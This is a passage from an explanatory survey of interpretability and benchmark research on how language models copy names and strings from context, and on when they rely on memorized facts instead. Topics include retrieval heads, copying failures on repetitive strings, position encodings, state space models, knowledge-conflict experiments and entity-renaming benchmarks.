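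The training mostly strengthened existing heads. Of the 30 highest-scoring heads, 24 were still in the top 30 after the first 20 billion tokens, and 28 or 29 stayed there between later checkpoints. Wu and colleagues had found the same in Llama 2, where the heads' scores before and after long-context training had a correlation of 0.84.

Training on short texts can improve how well a model uses distant context. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, trained models to prefer their own answers over those of a copy with its retrieval heads disabled. The training prompts averaged only 64 tokens. On a set of tasks with 128,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 46.4 to 48.7 points, but only to 47.2 when the copy had other heads disabled instead. The gains were smaller in Qwen3-8B, where retrieval is less concentrated in a few heads.

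A pass-or-fail test can miss much of this progress. Hunyuan-A13B answered every needle question correctly after 50 billion tokens of training, but the perplexity of the correct answer kept falling until about 150 billion, which means the model was still assigning that answer a higher probability.

Longer text can also make copying harder, even when the distance stays the same. Liang and colleagues kept the needle at a fixed distance from the question and added more text before the needle. Without long-context training, the answer became less predictable as the text grew.

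The softmax function is one likely reason. If a head assigns a score of 9 to the right position and 0 to 510 others, the right position receives 94% of the attention. With 8,000 others it receives 50%, and with 64,000 only 11%, although its score is still the highest.

In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in Qwen3-8B. The model had to follow a path through a long list of connections, copying the next step each time. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, its accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the retrieval heads still ranked the right connection in the top 5%, but its share of attention fell sharply. Ye and colleagues then used these heads to select relevant tokens and increased all heads' attention to those tokens. This raised the model's scores on two harder tests by up to 25% at 128,000 tokens, without further training.

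## When exact copying fails

A model can fail to copy a string that lies well within its context window, often because parts of the string repeat. To write the next symbol of a copy, the model must find the right place in the source, either by counting symbols or by matching text. Matching works only if the matched text occurs once in the source.

### By position or by context

A position-based method counts the symbols it has copied. After copying six, it looks up the seventh symbol of the source. A context-based method finds the last few symbols of the copy in the source and writes the symbol that follows them there, as induction heads do.

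Suppose the source is 01001011 and a context-based method matches the last three symbols:

| Copied so far | Last three symbols | What followed them in the source | Correct next symbol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 010 | 010 | 0 in one place, 1 in another | 0 |
| 010010 | 010 | 0 in one place, 1 in another | 1 |

The method has the same information at both points, but the correct answers differ, so it gets one wrong if it always breaks ties the same way. A method that counts gets both right. Matching four symbols would also fix the error here, because "0010" occurs only once, but a four-symbol sequence can repeat in a longer string.

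How long a match has to be depends on the string. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that a two-layer transformer can copy by matching $n$ symbols, and that it fails no more often than a run of $n$ symbols occurs twice in the source. For a random string of length $L$ over $D$ different symbols, the probability of such a repeat is

$$p < \frac{L^2}{D^n}$$

With 1,000 random letters, matching six letters is enough to bring this bound below 1%. With 1,000 random zeros and ones, it takes 27 symbols. Strings that are not random can contain much longer repeats.

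Jelassi and colleagues also trained a transformer to copy random letters, then put duplicate runs of letters in the test strings. Duplicates of up to four letters hardly affected its accuracy, but duplicates of five or more lowered it. A simple program that matches five letters copied about as well as the transformer, which suggests that the network had learned something similar.

### Tests on the models of mid-2026

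The largest models still have this problem, according to *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested five of them in June 2026: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6-Plus. Newer models have come out since.

The first task was to copy strings of two symbols, 128 to 4,095 symbols long. The researchers chose symbols that each model's tokenizer treats as single tokens, so the models did not have to deal with odd token boundaries. They made the strings in two ways:

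- *Recursive-flip* strings start from one symbol. At each round, the string becomes two copies of itself with a random symbol in between, so 0 might become 010 and then 0100010.
- *Imbalanced* strings consist of 95% "a" and 5% "b", in random order. On average, 19 "a"s separate one "b" from the next, and after ten of them the local context says almost nothing about how many are still to come.

The other task was closer to ordinary work. The models received 200 to 500 measurements from a simulated physical experiment, such as a pendulum or a triangle wave, and had to rewrite them as a Python list. The values repeated every two to ten steps.

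An answer counted as correct only if every item was right. All the models failed on a substantial share of the strings, and their accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%.

Wen and colleagues take the decline with length as a sign that the models learned a rule that works only for some lengths. They may be right, but the scoring requires every token to be correct, so scores would fall with length even if per-token accuracy stayed constant. A model that copied each token correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, would get 82% of 200-token strings entirely right and only 2% of 4,000-token strings.

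Their evidence on repetition is stronger because all the strings were the same length. They took a random block of 4 to 10 symbols, repeated it until the string had 1,000 symbols, and flipped each symbol with a probability between 2% and 30%. Fewer flips leave more blocks intact, so the string is more repetitive. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all copied less accurately as more blocks stayed intact, at every block length.

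We would expect this result from context matching. In a string with few flips, the last several symbols match hundreds of places, and in most of those places the pattern continues. A model that follows the majority will miss the exceptions. It can also lose count of the blocks it has written.

The extreme case is a string of identical characters, where matching the local context can't show the model its place in the string except at the ends. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that frontier models copy random strings accurately but fail on repetitive ones. Given 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 wrote too many in one case, too few in another and nothing in a third.

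These tests measure how well the network copies when it writes the answer more or less directly. Wen and colleagues ran Gemini with little step-by-step reasoning and switched reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen. The models might still solve the task with more reasoning, and a model that can run code could copy the string with a short program.

### Why counting is hard for a transformer

Position-based copying would avoid all these errors, but it is awkward for attention as most current models implement it. Suppose that a string of $n$ symbols is followed by a separator of $b$ tokens and then by the copy. When the model has just received one symbol of the copy, the source of the next symbol lies

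$$n + b - 1$$

positions back. With a separator of three tokens, this is 7 positions for a string of five symbols and 5 positions for a string of three. A head that always attends a fixed distance back can therefore copy strings of only one length.

Wen and colleagues proved that this prevents any one-layer transformer with a shift-invariant position encoding from copying all binary strings of up to five symbols. In a shift-invariant encoding, an attention score depends on the two tokens and the distance between them, but not on where they are in the text. Rotary encoding is shift-invariant.

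The proof uses four strings. In 00010 and 01000, the model has to predict the second symbol, and in 100 and 001, the third. In all four cases, it has just received a 0. With a three-token separator, the correct source is 7 positions back for the longer strings and 5 positions back for the shorter ones, and the symbol at the other distance is always wrong. The single layer cannot first work out the string's length and then use it to choose the distance.

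Two layers are enough for exact copying because the first can work out where each token is relative to the separator and other fixed markers, and the second can use this to line up the copy with the source. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with rotary encoding can copy every binary string up to a maximum length that grows almost as fast as the square of the size of its weights.

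This second theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Frontier models have many layers, so the one-layer result can't explain their failures. Wen and colleagues conclude that training leads models away from the position-based method, but acknowledge that no full theory explains why models with several layers fail.

### Signs of a mixture

When Wen and colleagues trained small transformers on random binary strings of up to 100 symbols, the models copied such strings perfectly but did poorly on imbalanced ones. They had apparently learned to match context, which nearly always works on short random strings. Models trained on imbalanced strings copied all kinds of strings almost perfectly up to the training length. The researchers tried four standard ways of handling position, but none let the models copy longer strings reliably.

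The researchers then looked at where the heads of a two-layer model attended. In the first layer, some attention went to the markers around the source string, which a model would need to work out positions. Some went to tokens at a fixed distance, which the researchers interpret as part of an induction mechanism. In the second layer, the head attended to the correct source but also, at regular intervals, to wrong tokens near it, even in a string of 100 symbols, which was within the training range. On longer strings, the attention to the markers became patchy and eventually broke down.

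Wen and colleagues conclude that the model mixes position-based and context-based copying. The position-based part fails on long strings and the context-based part fails on repetitive ones, which fits the results for the frontier models. But their evidence is attention maps of a few failed examples, which is weaker evidence than ablation, and a head that attends at a fixed distance may only be a previous-token head.

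### Positions in two dimensions

If the changing distance is the problem, one solution is 2D-RoPE, a method from Wen and colleagues that gives each token a row number and a column number, and starts a new row at every line break. Half of each query and key vector encodes the row, and the other half encodes the column. When the source is on one line and the copy is on another, each copied symbol is a fixed number of columns from its source, however long the string is. A single layer can then copy by attending to the token at that column offset in the source's row.

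One-layer models with this encoding, trained on strings of up to 100 symbols, copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times that length. The researchers also trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary web text, and then on copying imbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The share of strings that the models copied without error was:

| Position encoding | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
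| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary rotary | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-dimensional | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% |

The two models scored about equally well on tests of common-sense reasoning (45.9 and 46.8 points), so the change did not seem to harm them in other ways. The comparison also supports the diagnosis, since the models differed only in how they encoded position. Qwen3-8B, which uses ordinary rotary encoding, still failed after training on the same copying task.

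The method depends on line breaks. It lost most of its advantage when an asterisk separated the source from the copy instead, although a version that learns its own rows and columns still worked. Neither version has an obvious benefit for names in a novel, because a name can return at any point in a line and its column therefore doesn't help locate its last appearance.

### Text with ambiguous continuations

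Binary strings are an unusually hard test, and ordinary text repeats itself less. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested an intermediate case, using paragraphs of about 500 tokens in randomized Lorem Ipsum, the mock Latin that designers use as filler. The text looks like prose but has no meaning to help a model choose the next word.

The researchers called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it in different places. They aligned each copy with its source and noted the last correct token before each error. In models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, this token was almost always ambiguous. Some errors were small, but others started a long stretch of invented text, and the model never returned to the source.

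This result is less striking if many of the tokens were ambiguous to begin with, and Lorem Ipsum reuses a fairly small vocabulary. Still, the same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly. When text is meaningful, a model can use that meaning to choose between continuations, and it can often predict the next word without copying.

The models also copied strings of up to 50 letters and digits almost perfectly, even when characters repeated. Errors appeared in the longer paragraphs, where a model has more chances to take the wrong continuation.

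Fine-tuning did not remove the problem. Veitsman and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters to copy strings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. It copied perfectly when every token in the string was different, but made errors when tokens could repeat.

### Models with a fixed-size memory

A transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in its window, so a name in that window is always available to copy, even if the model attends to the wrong part of the text. Recurrent networks and state space models, such as Mamba, instead compress everything they have processed into a memory of fixed size. Long texts then take less computation to process, but the memory may no longer contain the name when the model has to copy it.

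A random string of $L$ symbols from an alphabet of $D$ symbols contains $L \log_2 D$ bits of information. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a model whose memory is more than one bit smaller than this will miscopy more than half of such strings, however it is trained.

The 2024 paper "Repeat After Me: Transformers are Better than State Space Models at Copying" compared Mamba with Pythia transformers trained on the same data. Each model received a passage of web text twice, followed by the passage's first word, and had to write the passage a third time. The smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, copied far better than the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion. Mamba was generally slightly better at predicting ordinary text, so its average loss did not reveal this weakness.

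Then the researchers shuffled the words in each passage. Both kinds of model got worse at copying, Mamba more so, and even the largest Mamba model never copied a 300-token passage correctly. Ordinary text is easier to compress because many of its words are predictable from the others. A model with a small memory can store the less predictable parts and fill in the rest. It can fill in much less of a shuffled passage or the spelling of an invented name.

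A name of fourteen random letters contains only 66 bits, so it would easily fit in the fixed-size state of a model like Mamba or an LSTM. The difficulty is selecting what to store. Jelassi and colleagues gave models a short sequence and asked for what came after it in a longer string. When the short sequence came first, Mamba and an LSTM could store only what followed it in the string, and they succeeded on strings much longer than those in training. When it came last, they did poorly on longer strings because they would have had to store everything. An invented name in a story is more like the second case, though a model might learn to store unusual names.

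These results come from 2024 models, and recurrent designs have since improved. In *Tasklets*, Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained 24 small architectures to copy strings of 128 tokens, among other tasks. Transformers still beat the state space models, but so did several newer recurrent designs that use the "delta rule". Before such a network stores a value under a key, it looks up what it already has under that key and replaces some or all of it. Older designs mostly add new information to the old or let all of the old information fade.

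Many recent models are hybrids that combine recurrent layers with attention. Qwen3.5, for example, has three delta-rule recurrent layers for every attention layer. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a two-layer hybrid of Mamba and attention can copy only the relevant tokens from any input. Like the proof for the two-layer transformer, this shows that suitable weights exist, but not that a model will learn them.

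*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tests which layers trained hybrids rely on. A model processes a context and then a question about it. Between the two, the experimenters keep either the recurrent memory or the attention layers' stored keys and values, and reset the other. They conclude that the model cannot use its recurrent memory to look up particular items. A hybrid that copies a distant name therefore probably does so through its attention layers.

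### Why the invented name is an easy case

By these standards, "zjakdmu bmijwxn" is easy to copy. It has only fourteen letters, and no pair of neighboring characters occurs twice in it, so once the name has begun, a short match is nearly always enough to find the next character. Teacher forcing also kept Al-Rfou and colleagues' model from drifting from the source, as a model can when it generates a long copy itself.

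Nothing in the passage indicates how many characters back the name is, so the model had to find it by its context rather than by counting. Its success is good evidence of context-based copying over more than 400 characters, but the same model might well have failed to copy a string of 300 identical letters.

A failure would be harder to interpret. Suppose a story mentions both Orlen Vastik and Orlen Dumarro, and a model continues "Orlen" with the wrong surname. This is the kind of copying error that Veitsman and colleagues found, because "Orlen" has two possible continuations. If both surnames are invented, the model can't have recalled either from training. A model with a fixed-size memory might instead lose the spelling and produce a vaguely similar name.

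A model that relied on recall from its training would make different errors. After the "z" of "zjakdmu", it might predict the "e" of "zero", and in the passage about Mary, Queen of Scots, it might name Elizabeth even though the edited text never does. To tell these failures apart, we need to check what the model predicted instead of the correct letter, as well as how low it ranked the correct letter.

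## When memory and context disagree

Tests with invented names show that a model can copy a name it has not memorized, but not what it does when the text contradicts an answer it learned in training. To test this, researchers take a fact that the model can recall and add a text that contradicts it. Copying and recall then produce different answers, so the output shows which one the model relied on.

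### Replacing the answer throughout a passage

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) built such tests automatically from existing questions and passages. The passage for the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?" is about the American declaration of war on Germany in April 1917. The researchers changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage, and the model still answered "Germany".

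Their software selects questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or place. It replaces the answer everywhere in the passage, so the original can no longer be copied from there. The question stays the same, and the replacement counts as the correct answer.

The researchers chose replacements in four ways, which they illustrate with the question of whom you meet at the gates of heaven:

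| Replacement | Where it comes from | Instead of "Saint Peter" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alias | other names for the same person or thing | Simon Peter |
| Corpus | answers of the same type in the same dataset | Mary Quant |
| Type swap | answers of a different type in the same dataset | the United Nations |
| Popularity | names of the same type, selected by Wikipedia page views | John Wayne |

Replacing a name with an alias doesn't contradict what the model has memorized, so it shows how much the edit itself affects the model's answers. Even with an alias, the model gave some other answer at least 15% of the time.

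To measure reliance on memory, the researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. If $p_o$ is the share of altered passages for which it still gives the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share for which it gives the substitute, the *memorization ratio* is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The ratio excludes answers that match neither name. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) lists one of the 2021 results as 17% original answers and 47% substitutes, which gives a ratio of 27%. The other 36% of answers are not counted.

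Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these leftover answers from the corpus replacements and found that almost half were inventions. For example, given a passage in which "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model translated the phrase as "the oiled bird". Others were flawed copies. Given a passage in which "New Amsterdam" defeated the Bay of Pigs invasion, the model answered "Amsterdam", which is closer to copying than to recall but counts as neither.

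These results come from T5, a model that generates free-form answers, after training on real search questions. The memorization ratio was 27% for new questions whose answers had appeared in the training set and only 1.5% for those whose answers had not. The ratio also rose with model size. For questions like those in training, it was below 15% in a model with 60 million parameters and at least 50% in one with 11 billion.

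The researchers largely removed the effect by adding altered passages to the training data, which reduced the 27% to 2%. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) uses the same kind of replacement to create training data for models that should answer from the documents they are given.

### Answers that survive when every passage changes

Chen and colleagues suspected that the reliance on memory came from using a single passage. Question-answering systems usually search for many passages, so the researchers tested one that reads up to 100 at a time and replaced the answer in all of them. The memorization ratio was 3.6% on the search questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. With one passage in both training and testing, the ratios were 14.1% and 34.8%.

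The number of passages used in training mattered more than the number used in the test. On the search questions, a model trained with 100 passages but tested with one had a ratio of just 1.5%. A set of 100 passages contained the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 49% for a single passage, and training rewards copying more when the passages contain the answer more often. Longpre and colleagues had also found that training models on less relevant passages raised the ratio.

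Chen and colleagues found that 2–15% of memorized answers remained even when the replacement appeared in every passage, depending on the questions and replacements. The highest share was 8 of 55 questions, where the replacement was a real answer from a different time, such as a more recent winner. With random names of the right type, about 5% of original answers remained on questions from the same source. A believable replacement may be less likely to override a memorized answer, but the numbers are too small to tell.

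Most of the answers the model still gave from memory seem to come from the last stage of training, when it learned to answer questions. With random replacements on the search questions, the memorization ratio was 4.1% when the original answer had occurred in that stage and 0.5% when it had not.

Memory played a larger part when the passages disagreed with each other. When Chen and colleagues replaced the answer in a random half of the passages that contained it, the model gave the original answer to 52% of the search questions and the substitute to 25%. On TriviaQA the split was 59% to 15%. They conclude that the model uses memory to break ties. The original passages may also have been more convincing, since an automatic replacement can leave a sentence that makes no sense.

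### Conflicts in recent models

Newer models follow a false statement more readily, at least when nothing else in the prompt argues against it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, to five models. Before each question came one confident sentence with a wrong answer, such as the wrong director of a film. In another version, the model first answered from memory and then received the false sentence as a new source. In a third, on 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The models gave the false answer this often:

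| Model | False sentence alone | After answering from memory | Told to use own knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

When the prompt told them to use only the document, all five models gave the document's false answer every time. For the three commercial models, the instruction therefore almost completely determined whether the answer came from the document or from memory. A false sentence in the document does not erase the memorized answer, and a high rate of copying may reflect only how the model interprets the task.

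The 98–99% figures include many questions for which the models had no correct memory to override, since they answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly without a document. But GPT-5.5 and Claude also followed the false sentence for 98.7% of the most popular subjects, which they were most likely to know. Popularity made a difference only after the model had committed to an answer, when GPT-5.5 switched to the false one for 95% of the obscure subjects and 71% of the popular ones.

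Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, recommend separating these cases in advance. They count a fact as known if the model answers correctly without any context. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, used a strict version of this check on five recent models, including GPT-5.4. They kept 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, then had another model write a document supporting a wrong answer.

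The models still adopted the wrong answer in most cases. Only about a third of their responses mentioned the conflict, and those responses were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini and the two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation for the user. Looking only at which answer the model chose would miss this.

The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, as earlier work found in 2021. But rephrasing the question, for example as a sentence to complete that starts with "Of course", changed the share of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points.

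They also varied the distance between the false statement and the question by inserting a passage about plant cells. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, 128 tokens of this filler raised the share of copied answers from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral models, the same filler lowered that share by 28 to 39 points. So we can't assume that a nearer source is more likely to override memory, even though it is usually easier to copy.

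It is also unclear which facts a model is most likely to keep when the context contradicts them. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are least likely to follow the context on facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that these properties are better predictors than popularity. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity had an effect, but that how often editors had revised the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, did not. Most of the questions in that study were about stable facts, which may explain the difference.

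### Switching between copying and recall

All these experiments change the text. Farahani and colleagues instead changed the model's internal state, to see whether they could switch a model from one source to the other while the text stayed the same. They worked as follows:

1. They took facts from 27 relations, such as the continent a place is on or the city where a person died. One fact was that Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica.
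2. They chose a false answer for each fact, here "Americas", and had a language model write two short sentences containing it. The relevant sentence placed Elkhorn Ridge in the Americas. The irrelevant one was about gardeners and heirloom seeds from the Americas.
3. They ran the model on both sentences and recorded its internal vector at the false answer in each layer.
4. They averaged these vectors over all the irrelevant sentences and over all the relevant ones, and subtracted one average from the other.
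5. They added a multiple of this difference to the model's internal state while it answered new questions.

For a layer $\ell$, the difference vector and the altered state are

$$v_\ell = \mu_\ell^{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{relevant}}, \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes the false answer look more like it does in an irrelevant sentence, which should favor recall, while a negative $\alpha$ should favor copying. Both sentences in each pair contain the same false answer, so the vector should not depend much on any particular name. But it may partly represent whether the sentence mentions the subject of the question, since only the relevant sentences do.

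To restore recall, the researchers started from prompts with a direct false statement, which the models almost always copied. To induce copying, they started from prompts in which the false answer appeared only in a vague sentence about records or archives, which the models usually ignored. They used questions from two datasets, PopQA and EntityQuestions, and kept those for which a model could produce both answers. With the question before the context, the highest success rates in any layer were:

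| Model | Dataset | Recall restored ($\alpha = 30$) | Copying induced ($\alpha = -3$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-2B | PopQA | 66% | 34% |
| Gemma2-2B | EntityQuestions | 53% | 38% |
| T5Gemma-2B | PopQA | 74% | 46% |
| T5Gemma-2B | EntityQuestions | 74% | 39% |
| OLMo-2 1B | PopQA | 25% | 15% |
| OLMo-2 1B | EntityQuestions | 36% | 17% |

These figures come from the caption of the paper's main chart. Its text gives 42% instead of 53% for recall in Gemma on EntityQuestions, and 54% instead of 46% for copying in T5Gemma on PopQA. The paper has no table of results that would show which figures are right.

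Farahani and colleagues subtitle their paper "Copying Is Easier to Induce Than Recall", and by "easier" they mean that copying takes a smaller change to the model's state, even though the success rates are higher for recall. A multiple of 3 was enough for copying, compared with 30 for recall. They could induce copying by changing the state at the false answer, at the subject or at the last token of the prompt, and the model's text stayed fluent. Recall returned only when they changed the state at the false answer, and perplexity rose sharply.

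Their measurements of attention in Gemma suggest why the position matters. When pushed toward recall, the model attended less to the false answer in later layers and more to the subject of the question, and probability then moved from the false answer to the true one. A change at the last token had no such effect, perhaps because the model had already copied the false answer from the context. The vector apparently has to interrupt copying that is under way to restore recall, whereas a small push is enough to start copying.

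The experiment's design may partly explain the asymmetry. The prompt instructed the models to copy an answer from the context if there was one and to use their own knowledge otherwise, which already favors copying. The two directions also started from different sentences, one direct and one vague. Copying was hard to induce in Gemma when the context came before the question, with a success rate of only 3% on both datasets, compared with 54% and 43% for recall. The result is good evidence that a model can hold both answers at once and that a change in one layer can change which one it gives, but weaker evidence that models in general have a stronger tendency to copy.

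### A strange name or a believable one

If we replaced "Germany" in the wartime passage with the invented name "Zjakdmu" instead of "Taiwan", the passage would still conflict with the model's memory that the United States fought Germany. To remove the conflict, we would also have to rename the United States and the war, so that the question no longer matched anything in memory. But if the model answered "Zjakdmu", we could rule out that it had recalled the name from memory.

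A model can copy the replacement "Taiwan" by its meaning or its tokens, and the main obstacle is the competing answer from memory. Because a model can copy "Zjakdmu" only by its tokens, if it answers "Germany" it may have relied on memory, treated the strange word as a typo, or failed to spell it.

Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, compared real names with random strings such as "Uqlcs". Their models answer by marking a stretch of the passage, so they cannot write a memorized name that the passage lacks. The researchers renamed the answer everywhere and measured how often the model BERT marked exactly the right words:

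| Name in the passage | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 81.2% | 73.4% |
| Another answer from the test set | 78.7% | 59.0% |
| Real name from a public list | 78.8% | 50.4% |
| Random string | 76.9% | 25.4% |

Random strings hurt performance most on both datasets, but the difference between the datasets is much larger. People marked the answers in SQuAD's passages, while TriviaQA's passages came from an automatic search for the answer, and some contain no evidence for it. Yan and colleagues think that models trained on such passages learn to pick names they associate with the question. In 87% of the errors with random strings on TriviaQA, BERT marked words that did not overlap with the right answer. Trouble spelling the names cannot explain this, because the model only had to point to the name.

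A strange name can also be easier to copy than a familiar one. A model may have learned that Taiwan was not at war with the United States in 1917, but it has learned nothing about Zjakdmu that would make the sentence false. Known facts also ruled out some of the false answers that Llama resisted in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. One answer named a director who had died in 1954 as the director of *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008. Luo and colleagues likewise found that models were best at resisting an older set of documents with openly absurd claims, which conflict more with what a model has learned than a believable false name does.

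The most direct comparison of real and invented replacements found very little difference. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), nine open models turned short lists of facts into sentences. The facts were true, false with real names swapped in, or fictional with invented names. Another model rated each sentence's faithfulness to its input from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.49 for true facts, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for false ones.

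Even these gaps may come from the judge rather than the models that wrote the sentences. Compared with human raters, the judge scored true facts more leniently than false ones, and this bias was larger than the gap it reported. A different judge put the penalty for false facts more than three times as high. The task also gave memory little chance to interfere, since the models only had to restate the input, and many of the facts concerned Czech and Slovak topics that the smaller models had learned little about. In individual cases, a model did replace a fact in the input with one from memory. Given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year.

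Some researchers now choose invented names that look less strange. *MemoReason* (2026) requires names to be clearly fictional but pronounceable for English speakers, and it excludes nonsense strings and slight changes to real names. "Zjakdmu bmijwxn" would fail these rules. A pronounceable name is less likely to look like a typo, but its spelling is easier to guess, so a correct letter is weaker evidence of copying.

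## Replacing names throughout stories and test sets

A model that has memorized *Dracula* can answer questions about the novel without using the copy in its context window. Many benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models, draw on famous books and articles, so a high score may only show how well the model has memorized the text. Some benchmark designers therefore change names throughout whole documents, as Al-Rfou and colleagues did in one passage, and make the same changes in the questions and answers.

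### Numbered markers in news stories

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, replaced the names in about 300,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Both websites publish bullet-point summaries with their articles. The researchers turned these summaries into about a million fill-in-the-blank questions by removing one name or other entity at a time. In one question, the blank is the name of the producer who will not press charges against the television host Jeremy Clarkson. The answer, Oisin Tymon, is in the article.

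A model can often fill such blanks without the article. Given the headline "Could Saccharin help beat X?", a model trained on the Daily Mail would choose "cancer", because the paper so often writes about beating cancer. To prevent this, the researchers took three steps:

1. They ran a coreference system, software that works out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. It groups "Jeremy Clarkson" with "Clarkson".
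2. They replaced each group with a marker. Clarkson became "ent212" and Tymon "ent193", in the article as well as the question.
3. They shuffled the markers every time the model received the article.

Without the first step, Clarkson might get two markers, and the article would seem to be about two men. The second step removes the names that a model could connect to outside knowledge. The third step is needed because the model also trains on these articles. If Clarkson were always "ent212", the model could learn facts about "ent212" just as it can about "Clarkson".

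Like the nonce name in the 2018 test, a marker gives no information about the person. But each marker is a single token, so the model does not have to spell out an unfamiliar string, and the test measures only whether it finds the right person.

A model can answer some of these questions by guessing, without recalling anything, so Hermann and colleagues go too far in concluding that the scores truly measure reading comprehension. An article contains about 26 different entities on average, but always guessing the most frequent one gives the right answer to 30.5% of the CNN questions and 25.6% of the Daily Mail ones. The answer is among the ten most frequent entities about 85% of the time.

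### The name cloze

In the reverse test, the model has no name to copy. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) took 40–60 token passages, each containing only one name, a character's, from 571 works of fiction. They masked the name and asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to supply it, a task they call a *name cloze*. In a passage from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, the narrator silently curses someone for not giving her a biography of the man she is about to interview. GPT-4 correctly answered "Kate".

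Nothing in the passage points to that name. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the test, would be right 0.6% of the time. One of the researchers tried to guess the names from the passages alone and got none right. On well-known books, the models did far better:

| Book | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% |
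| *The Scarlet Letter* | 74% | 29% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 62% | 13% |
| *Dracula* | 61% | 8% |
| *1984* | 57% | 30% |

These scores are among the highest. GPT-4 averaged 24% on novels from before 1923 and on science fiction and fantasy, but only about 2% on novels by Black authors and on English-language fiction from outside Britain and the United States. For books out of copyright, its score correlated at 0.74 with the number of Google results for phrases from the book.

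BERT, an older model, is a useful check because the researchers could look at some of its training data. It scored 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*, which was in that data, and close to zero on every other book.

A model could answer the name cloze, which Chang and colleagues treat as a test of exact memorization, by recognizing the book and naming its main character. This would work especially well for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) point out in *OWL* that names like "Alice" are overrepresented in the 2023 passages, and they balanced the names in their own test. A high score therefore shows that the model knows the book, but not necessarily that it has memorized the sentence.

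Memorized books also affected the models' errors. Chang and colleagues compared two sets of names of equal size, one from the books GPT-4 had memorized best and one from those it had memorized least. When GPT-4 gave a wrong name for a passage from another book, the name was about four times as likely to come from the first set as from the second (assuming the researchers used natural logarithms). A model that fails to copy a name may therefore substitute one from a famous novel.

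### How much a name reveals

Replacing names works best if models rely on them to recognize a text. Srivastava and colleagues tested this with passages from 20 English novels. They used the original text, published translations into Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese, and new machine translations into six languages in which they had found no published translation, including Yoruba and Tahitian. They asked a range of models for the title and author of each passage. On average, the models identified this many:

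| Passage | English | Published translations | New translations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the character's name | 63.8% | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| With the name masked | 33.6% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Masking one name halved the score in English and reduced it even more in translation. The missing name was probably the main reason, since other passages that had never contained a name gave similar results. The mask might also have lowered the score by making the text look odd.

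The models still recognized a third of the English passages without the name, and these passages averaged only about 65 tokens. A whole novel gives a model many more clues. Replacing names makes recall harder, but the model may still recognize the text.

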